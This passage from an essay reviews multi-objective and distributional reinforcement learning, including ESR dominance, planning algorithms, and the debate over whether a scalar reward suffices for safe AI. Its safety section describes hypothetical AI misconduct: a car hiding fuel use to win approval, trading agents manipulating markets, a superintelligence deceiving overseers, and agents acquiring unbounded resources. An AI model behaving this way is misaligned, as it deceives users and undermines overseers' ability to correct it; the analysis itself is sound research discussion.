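The convex distributional undominated set (CDUS) is smaller because it also drops any policy that a mixture of other policies dominates. Suppose a half-and-half mixture of A and B dominates C. Every risk-averse user then prefers the mixture to C. Under ESR, a mixture is never worth more than the better of its policies, so such a user can take whichever of A and B suits them better. A linear program searches for suitable mixing weights. The CDUS always contains the convex hull. It may not contain the Pareto front, though it did in all the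 reported experiments.

### Learning the set

The 2021 paper includes a learning algorithm for bandits. It counts how often each arm has produced each return, turns the counts into cumulative probabilities, and finds the arms that look undominated. It then pulls one of these at random and repeats. A bonus that shrinks as an arm accumulates pulls keeps the algorithm from ruling out an arm too early. The bonus depends on how many arms the true ESR set contains, so the designer has to know the size of the set before the algorithm has found it.

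In the thesis, the learner reached a perfect score on the five-armed bandit after about 150,000 pulls. That is a lot for five arms with two outcomes each, but an arm counts as found only when its estimated cumulative probabilities are within 0.01 of the true values. As Hayes acknowledges, calculating the score requires knowing the correct ESR set, so it can't be used for most practical problems.

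In another test the arms are five vaccines, rated from 0 to 5 for safety and effectiveness. Vaccine 3 averages 3.8 for safety and 3.5 for effectiveness, while vaccine 1 averages 3.7 and 1.85, so comparing averages eliminates vaccine 1. But vaccine 3 has a 20 per cent chance of a safety rating of 1, and vaccine 1's safety rating never falls below 2. Both vaccines are in the ESR set, and a cautious traveller might well choose vaccine 1.

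In *Decision-Theoretic Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, Hayes, Roijers and colleagues (2022) propose multi-objective distributional value iteration for decisions that unfold over several steps. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and repeatedly updates it from the values of the states that can follow. Their version stores a set of return distributions for each state. For each action, it takes the distributions stored for every possible next state, shifts them by the reward, weights them by the probability of reaching that state, and forms all the combinations. It then pools the results for all actions and deletes any distribution that another ESR-dominates. The algorithm is a planning method rather than a learning method because it needs the environment's exact probabilities.

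They tested the algorithm on Space Traders, in which a ship delivers cargo to another planet and returns home while avoiding pirates. The objectives are completing the mission and saving time. With two steps and three actions at each, there are nine policies, and the algorithm keeps six.

| Policy | Success | Failure | Average (success, time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% after 22 time units | None | (1, −22) |
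| 2 | 90% after 16 | 10% after 1 | (0.9, −14.5) |
| 3 | 76.5% after 8 | 15% at once; 8.5% after 7 | (0.765, −6.7) |
| 4 | 85% after 10 | 15% at once | (0.85, −8.5) |
| 5 | 72.25% at once | 27.75% at once | (0.7225, 0) |
| 6 | 76.5% after 6 | 10% after 1; 13.5% after 6 | (0.765, −5.5) |

The Pareto front leaves out policy 3 because policy 6 succeeds equally often and is faster on average. But most of policy 3's failures happen immediately, while most of policy 6's happen after six time units. An owner who could send a second ship if the first was lost early might prefer policy 3.

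Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley also used this problem to show a mixture of policies 4 and 1 beating a compromise, policy 2, on averages. But if the cargo has to be home within 16 time units, policy 2 succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the mixture only 55 per cent.

In the thesis, Hayes also applies the algorithm to Resource Gathering, where an agent collects two resources on a grid and may be attacked on the way. The ESR set has eight policies. A user who wants both resources can have them in 18 steps with no chance of attack, in 14 steps with a 10 per cent chance, or in 12 steps with a 19 per cent chance. It is useful to see these options side by side, but the set also includes a 16-step policy with a 10 per cent chance of attack, which looks worse than the 14-step one. It stays in the set only because an attack would end the run four steps sooner. The test therefore keeps some policies that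 few people would want.

### Several agents at once

The number of policies grows much faster when several agents act together. Eight agents with four actions each have 65,536 joint actions. In many problems, though, each agent affects only a few others, and a coordination graph shows which ones. The total return is then a sum of local payoffs, each depending on a small group of agents.

Hayes's algorithm, distributional multi-objective variable elimination, uses this structure to remove the agents one by one. Suppose village A shares a mine only with village B. For each place B might send its workers, the algorithm finds which of A's choices give undominated return distributions and stores those distributions under B's choice. It then removes A, moves on to B, and continues until no agents remain and the stored distributions describe the whole group. Earlier versions did this with average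 vectors instead of distributions. Discarding dominated options early is safe if the local payoffs vary independently once everyone has chosen, because adding the same independent payoff to two distributions cannot reverse which one dominates. It is less clearly safe when one disturbance, such as a storm, affects several groups at once.

On a randomly generated graph with eight agents, seven local payoffs and two objectives, the ESR set contained 156 policies. This was only a quarter of one per cent of the joint actions, but still far too many for a person to compare one by one. Hayes suggests that the user first look at a plot of the averages and then examine the full distributions of the policies that seem interesting. The set included the whole Pareto front and some policies outside it. The exact count may partly depend on rounding, since the algorithm sorted returns into bins one unit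 wide, while each local payoff was a real number between 0 and 5.

Mining Day is meant to be more realistic. A company wants gold and silver, and each of seven villages has a van that can take its two to five workers to one of a few nearby mines. Each additional worker at a mine raises output per worker by 3 per cent. Hayes argues that because metal prices change daily, it is better to compute a set of plans once than to replan every morning.

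But the guide itself gives goods sold at market prices as an example where the convex hull is enough. A return distribution would also reveal little risk, because the random variation at each mine has a standard deviation of only 0.01, against base rates of up to 1 per worker. Mining Day shows that the algorithm can handle a structured problem, but it gives the company no reason to want the ESR set.

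Wind farms are a better example. An upstream turbine takes energy out of the wind and creates turbulence for the turbines behind it. Turning it slightly away from the wind lowers its own output but can raise the farm's total. The operator wants power without too much wear and must comply with contracts and grid rules at all times, so good average performance is not enough. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2022) applies variable elimination to simulated farms of different sizes.

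Power and turbulence are continuous quantities, which bins represent poorly, so they learn the return distributions with a generative flow model called real-NVP. It learns an invertible function f that turns the observed returns into draws from a simple distribution Z. The density of a return x is then

p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det ∇f(x)|,

where the determinant corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Determinants are normally expensive to compute. Real-NVP builds f from layers that each change only some of the numbers, which reduces the determinant to a product of a few terms. The model learns from FLORIS, a simulator of turbine wakes, and variable elimination then works on the learned distributions. The dominance test still needs cumulative probabilities, which a density does not supply directly, so comparing policies remains extra work.

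### How far the methods scale

The thesis names four limitations: its binned (categorical) distributions, the shortage of benchmarks and evaluation metrics, its restriction to discrete states and actions, and the lack of a computational analysis. The bins are the most obvious obstacle, because a table with N bins for each of d objectives has Nᵈ cells. Resource Gathering has four objectives with 25 bins each, so a single distribution takes 390,625 cells. Mining Day has two objectives with 1,001 bins each, which makes about a million.

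Röpke and colleagues provide some of the missing measurements. They adapted Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from experience, to find the DUS, and tested it on randomly generated problems with five runs at each problem size.

| Problem | States | Actions | Maximum steps | Average running time | Policies in the DUS | Share in the CDUS | Share on the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
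| Small | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 min 21 s | 13 | 96% | 40% |
| Medium | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 h 49 min | 372 | 61% | 6% |
| Large | 15 | 4 | 7 | 17 h 1 min | 639 | 53% | 3% |

A "large" problem here has only 15 states, and one run on a problem of that size took almost 28 hours on a single processor core. To finish, the algorithm had to round the distributions and merge similar ones whenever a stored set grew too big, so its output is an approximation. The size of the output is as much of a problem as the running time. On the large problems, even the CDUS holds roughly 340 policies, compared with about 20 on the Pareto front.

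Some recent research still focuses on averages. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) examine how Q-learning with vector values goes wrong in random environments, particularly under SER. Other researchers have begun to train neural networks to approximate vector return distributions, which avoids the huge tables and can handle more objectives. But training a network to find one good policy for a known utility function does not determine which policies to show a user whose preferences are unknown.

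## Is a scalar reward enough for general and safe AI?

Some prominent researchers in reinforcement learning doubt that an agent ever needs more than one reward. After a 2015 talk on multi-objective learning, Richard Sutton told the speakers that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", according to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, an AI safety forum post by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley.

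Sutton and three colleagues at the AI company DeepMind later made a broader claim in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). Their reward-is-enough hypothesis is that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve one goal, maximising reward. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about where they are. Their main evidence from computing is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a board game, −1 for losing and 0 until the final step, yet discovered new opening sequences in Go. They conjecture that an agent learning by trial and error in a world as rich as ours would develop general intelligence, though they do not guarantee how quickly.

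Silver and colleagues define reward as a single number that arrives at every time step. They hold that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and they treat multi-objective learning as a special case. They also distinguish their hypothesis from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Sutton's hypothesis is about which goals a designer can express, whereas theirs is about which abilities an agent picks up while pursuing almost any goal, and it is harder to refute. A commenter under the forum post observed that the paper's supporting arguments would work just as well if "the laws of physics" replaced "reward maximisation" throughout.

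### The reply

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and ten colleagues, including Hayes as seventh author, accept that maximising reward is important but deny that a single number is adequate. They agree with Silver and colleagues that a scalar reward can produce knowledge, learning, imitation and basic language, but disagree about perception, social intelligence, generalisation and the full range of human language, in which a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust.

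They first repeat the familiar argument that weighted sums miss some of the best compromises. They add that no single number can represent lexicographic preferences, which rank objectives in strict order and use each one only to break ties in those above it. In their view, an agent with a scalar reward also adapts poorly when goals change. Finally, they argue that scalar rewards are a special case of vector rewards, rather than the reverse. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also handles scalars, while merging a vector into one number loses information.

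The reply also argues from biology that animals pursue food, water, company and sex as separate goals, even though evolution selects for reproduction. A region at the front of the brain may put these goals on a common scale, but their weights depend on context, so food counts for more when the animal is hungry. This is weak evidence against a scalar reward, because a designer can write a single reward function that gives more reward for food whenever the state includes hunger.

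Evolution is also an awkward example for the reply because a process with one objective produced animals with many. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial agent might likewise develop its own internal rewards. They answer that designing several rewards directly is more practical, but concede that this is not an argument against the hypothesis itself.

Their argument about social intelligence relies on game theory. A game with scalar payoffs has a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but a game with vector payoffs may not have one. If each player cares about single plays of the game (ESR), applying the utility functions to every outcome gives an ordinary game with one payoff per player, so an equilibrium exists. An equilibrium may not exist when players with non-linear utility functions care about averages (SER). Röpke's (2026) dissertation shows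 how to reduce multi-objective games to single-objective ones, which lets researchers transfer algorithms between the two. The settings therefore have more in common than the reply's phrase "fundamentally different" suggests.

### Turning a known utility function into one reward

The reply's case is weakest when the designer knows the user's utility function u and the user cares about each run. The designer can then pay the agent the change in utility at each step:

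r_t = u(R_t) − u(R_{t−1}),

where R_t is the vector of rewards collected up to step t. When one adds up these payments over a run of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving u(R_T) − u(R₀). The second term is the same for every policy, so an agent that maximises the expected sum also maximises the expected utility of the run.

This solves the earlier puzzle of the two villages, in which an agent rewarded with the smaller number at each step got nothing for delivering (4, 0) and then (0, 4). If its reward is the change in utility instead, it gets 0 for the first delivery and 4 for the second. The agent must not discount these rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second would count as only 3.6, and a slower plan with the same result would score lower.

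Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a more general version in which u can depend on everything that has happened. They point out that the reward hypothesis then holds trivially, but that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. The village problem needs much less memory because it only requires the running totals, which are the augmented state that agents with non-linear utilities need anyway.

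Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue that a designer who combines objectives non-linearly must withhold all reward until the run ends, which slows learning. The designer can avoid this by rewarding the agent at each step for the change in utility. In Fishwood, for example, the agent would receive 1 as soon as it had the fish and wood for another meal. If a later step undoes an earlier gain, the reward for that step is negative. Vamplew and his colleagues also ask why an agent that already tracks each objective should not learn from those numbers directly. That is a good practical argument for vectors, but it does not show that a scalar reward would fail.

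Bowling and colleagues also work out when a reward can depend on the latest step alone. The user's preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Without discounting, the fifth requires that, given two equally likely histories, the user does not care which one has an extra event added at the start.

The user in the village example does care which history the extra event follows. Suppose the two histories are a delivery of (4, 0) and a delivery of (0, 4), and the extra event is another delivery of (4, 0). Adding it to the second history gives totals of (4, 4) and an expected utility of 2, while adding it to the first gives (8, 0) and an expected utility of 0. No discount factor removes this difference, so the user's reward has to depend on past deliveries.

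Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they do not let the designer add running totals to the state. For rules that rank policies by their average return on each objective, they prove that a scalar reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards gives the same ranking. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes rules that maximise the worst-performing objective, count how many targets a policy meets, or maximise one objective once another has passed a threshold.

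Skalse and Abate's standard is demanding because the reward has to rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones. If the designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to come out best, and that policy depends only on the current state, some scalar reward will always work. They defend the stricter standard by arguing that algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the other policies matters too.

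### Preferences that one reward cannot capture

Rewarding the agent with the change in utility does not work under SER. If the user in the village example cares about average deliveries, a coin toss between two equally lopsided plans is better than either plan alone. But with any scalar reward, even one that depends on the entire history, the expected total for the coin toss lies between the totals for the two plans, so it can never exceed both. This user violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing two equally good options cannot produce a better one.

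Lexicographic preferences violate another axiom, continuity. Someone who puts safety strictly first would not accept the slightest increase in risk for any gain in output, so no finite weight on safety is always large enough. Vamplew and colleagues are right that a scalar reward cannot represent such preferences, but neither can a utility function, the field's usual tool, because it also returns a single number. An algorithm would have to compare the vectors directly. Few designers would want so strict a rule, since a power plant that followed it would never start up if starting added any risk.

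The axioms also assume that the user can compare any two outcomes. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being indifferent between two things from having no preference at all, and the latter may be how some people feel about justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise concludes that a reward function can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable parts. This supports offering users a set of policies, since they can inspect real options without first giving everything a numerical value.

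Some goals are hard to express even with vector rewards. Skalse and Abate describe tasks that depend on what an agent could have done, such as always being *able* to return to its starting point. They prove that scalar rewards usually cannot express these tasks. Adding more rewards of the same kind does not obviously help, because each one depends only on what the agent did.

The argument about changing preferences holds up well. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained on one reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes much more expensive, engineers have to redefine the reward and retrain the car. A car that has learned policies for different priorities can switch to a suitable one immediately. Rewarding the car for the change in utility doesn't help, because the designer has to fix the utility function u before training.

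Silver and colleagues have a possible answer, since they allow people to supply the reward, for instance through a thumbs-up or a questionnaire. A car rewarded by its owner's approval has an incentive to detect that the owner now worries about fuel, but also to win approval in unwanted ways, such as hiding how much fuel it uses.

### The safety case

The reply's argument about safety applies even if a scalar reward can produce general intelligence. Silver and colleagues illustrate their claim that almost any reward could lead to intelligence with an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might study the tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and even build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and consumes all available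 resources to make paperclips. They also give a more ordinary example, in which software agents trade homeowners' surplus solar power and find that bluffing or manipulating the market is profitable.

A second reward does not by itself remove the danger. An agent that combines pebbles and human welfare through a utility function still maximises one number, and it still gives no weight to anything the designer leaves out. A designer could also account for harm with a single reward, by subtracting a penalty from the pebble reward. Separate rewards make an agent safer only if they help people specify what they want, spot mistakes and correct them.

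There is limited evidence that multi-objective rewards make AI safer. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that, on some problems in their research on side effects, tuning a single-objective agent to behave safely was much harder and slower than tuning a multi-objective one. One commenter asked what their approach offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. A reply argued that designers would be less likely to misspecify the reward, and that an agent could treat rival ethical frameworks as separate objectives and look for a compromise when they conflict.

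The more persuasive part of the safety case starts from the assumption that designers will make mistakes. Vamplew and colleagues argue that people disagree about ethics, that their priorities change, and that the engineers who build a system are rarely ethicists or lawyers. They therefore propose the review-and-adjust cycle from the practical guide as a safeguard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities:

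1. The agent computes the best policies for all possible utility functions.
2. An overseer selects one, and the agent carries it out.
3. After an incident or at a regular inspection, the overseer reviews the results and the agent's explanation of the trade-offs it made.
4. The overseer can then choose another policy, change the utility function or add a missing objective.

They also want the agent to recognise when it does not know which trade-off people would prefer. Suppose a parrot escapes in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should ask a responsible person or, if it can't reach one, shut down safely. If the parrot is already flying into the machinery, the system has to act at once and report its decision for review. But a vector reward doesn't measure the agent's uncertainty, and Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge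 that doing so takes additional probabilistic methods. An agent that was unsure about a scalar reward could also defer to people. The advantage of separate objectives is that the agent can say which ones conflict.

Current methods for preserving return distributions can take hours on even tiny problems, so the first step of the cycle is far beyond them. The third step depends on the overseer, who may be a human, the AGI itself or another AGI. An AGI's review of its own conduct offers little protection against flaws in its judgement. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent system might deceive human overseers or be too complex for them to understand, so their approach may not keep it manageable. They argue that attempting oversight is still better than not trying, and that separate objectives would make the system more transparent.

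### What Hayes has argued alone

The reply that Hayes signed calls these safeguards a "moral imperative" for AI designers. Hayes wrote the thesis alone a few months later, and it is more restrained. In it, Hayes accepts that scalar rewards suit many problems and advocates vector rewards for problems with several objectives. The thesis repeats the reply's arguments about special cases, fixed weights and changing preferences, but leaves out the biology and the paperclip maximiser. A footnote puts AGI outside its scope.

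Hayes raises a more immediate safety concern in the thesis, extending the guide's objection to engineers choosing the weights. An engineer who doesn't know the field may choose weights that cause serious side effects, so Hayes considers who makes the choice a moral and ethical matter.

Several of Hayes's co-authors have written more about AI safety without Hayes. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley call multi-objective methods essential for aligning AI with human interests. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues discuss safety, ethics, fairness and explainability in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* (2021). Hayes lists trustworthy AI as a direction for future work, but the strongest claims about AGI come from papers with several authors or from these co-authors.

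### Utility functions for a single reward

Hayes also co-signed a later paper that applies the same ideas to agents with one reward. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that designers keep the reward, which records what happened, separate from the utility function, which expresses how much the user values it. They give the example of a mining company that can carry on as usual or gamble on exploratory digging. If it mines too little, it will break its contracts. The company's utility is

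u_h = d × q − c × (p + h),

where q is the amount mined, d is the price per unit, c is 1 if the company breaks its contracts and 0 otherwise, p is the contractual penalty, and h is the cost of the damage to its reputation. Because h is hard to estimate, the agent learns policies for a range of values and the managers choose among them.

For instance, suppose the usual method reliably yields 100 units, while exploration yields either 300 or nothing at even odds, and the company breaks its contracts only if it finds nothing. With a price of 1 and a penalty of 20, the usual method is worth 100 and exploration is worth 140 − h/2. Exploration is therefore better only if h, the cost of the damage to the company's reputation, is below 80. The managers only need to judge whether h is above or below 80, not estimate it exactly.

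Vamplew and colleagues suggest treating attitudes to risk and the discount factor in the same way, so that users can see how each setting changes the agent's behaviour before they choose. These examples narrow the claim in the 2022 reply. The mining agent's reward is a single number, the amount mined, but the company can change its priorities without retraining the agent because the designer has kept the reward separate from the user's preferences. A vector reward is necessary when those preferences depend on several outcomes that one number cannot record.

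The paper also proposes an agent whose utility is highest when its total reward R equals a target ω. The utility is −|ω − R|, so with a target of 10, collecting 12 units is as bad as collecting 8. The agent therefore has no incentive to take more than its share of a common resource. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could achieve this by redefining the reward, but say that their approach makes it easier to compare different targets.

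This utility function breaks the assumption behind the Pareto front and ESR dominance that users always prefer more of each objective. If one policy always returns 10 and another always returns 12, both tests discard the first, even though this user wants it. The agent also still maximises utility. If it cannot be certain that it has collected exactly 10 units, it has a reason to keep checking and correcting the total, and the utility function does not limit the resources it may use to do so.
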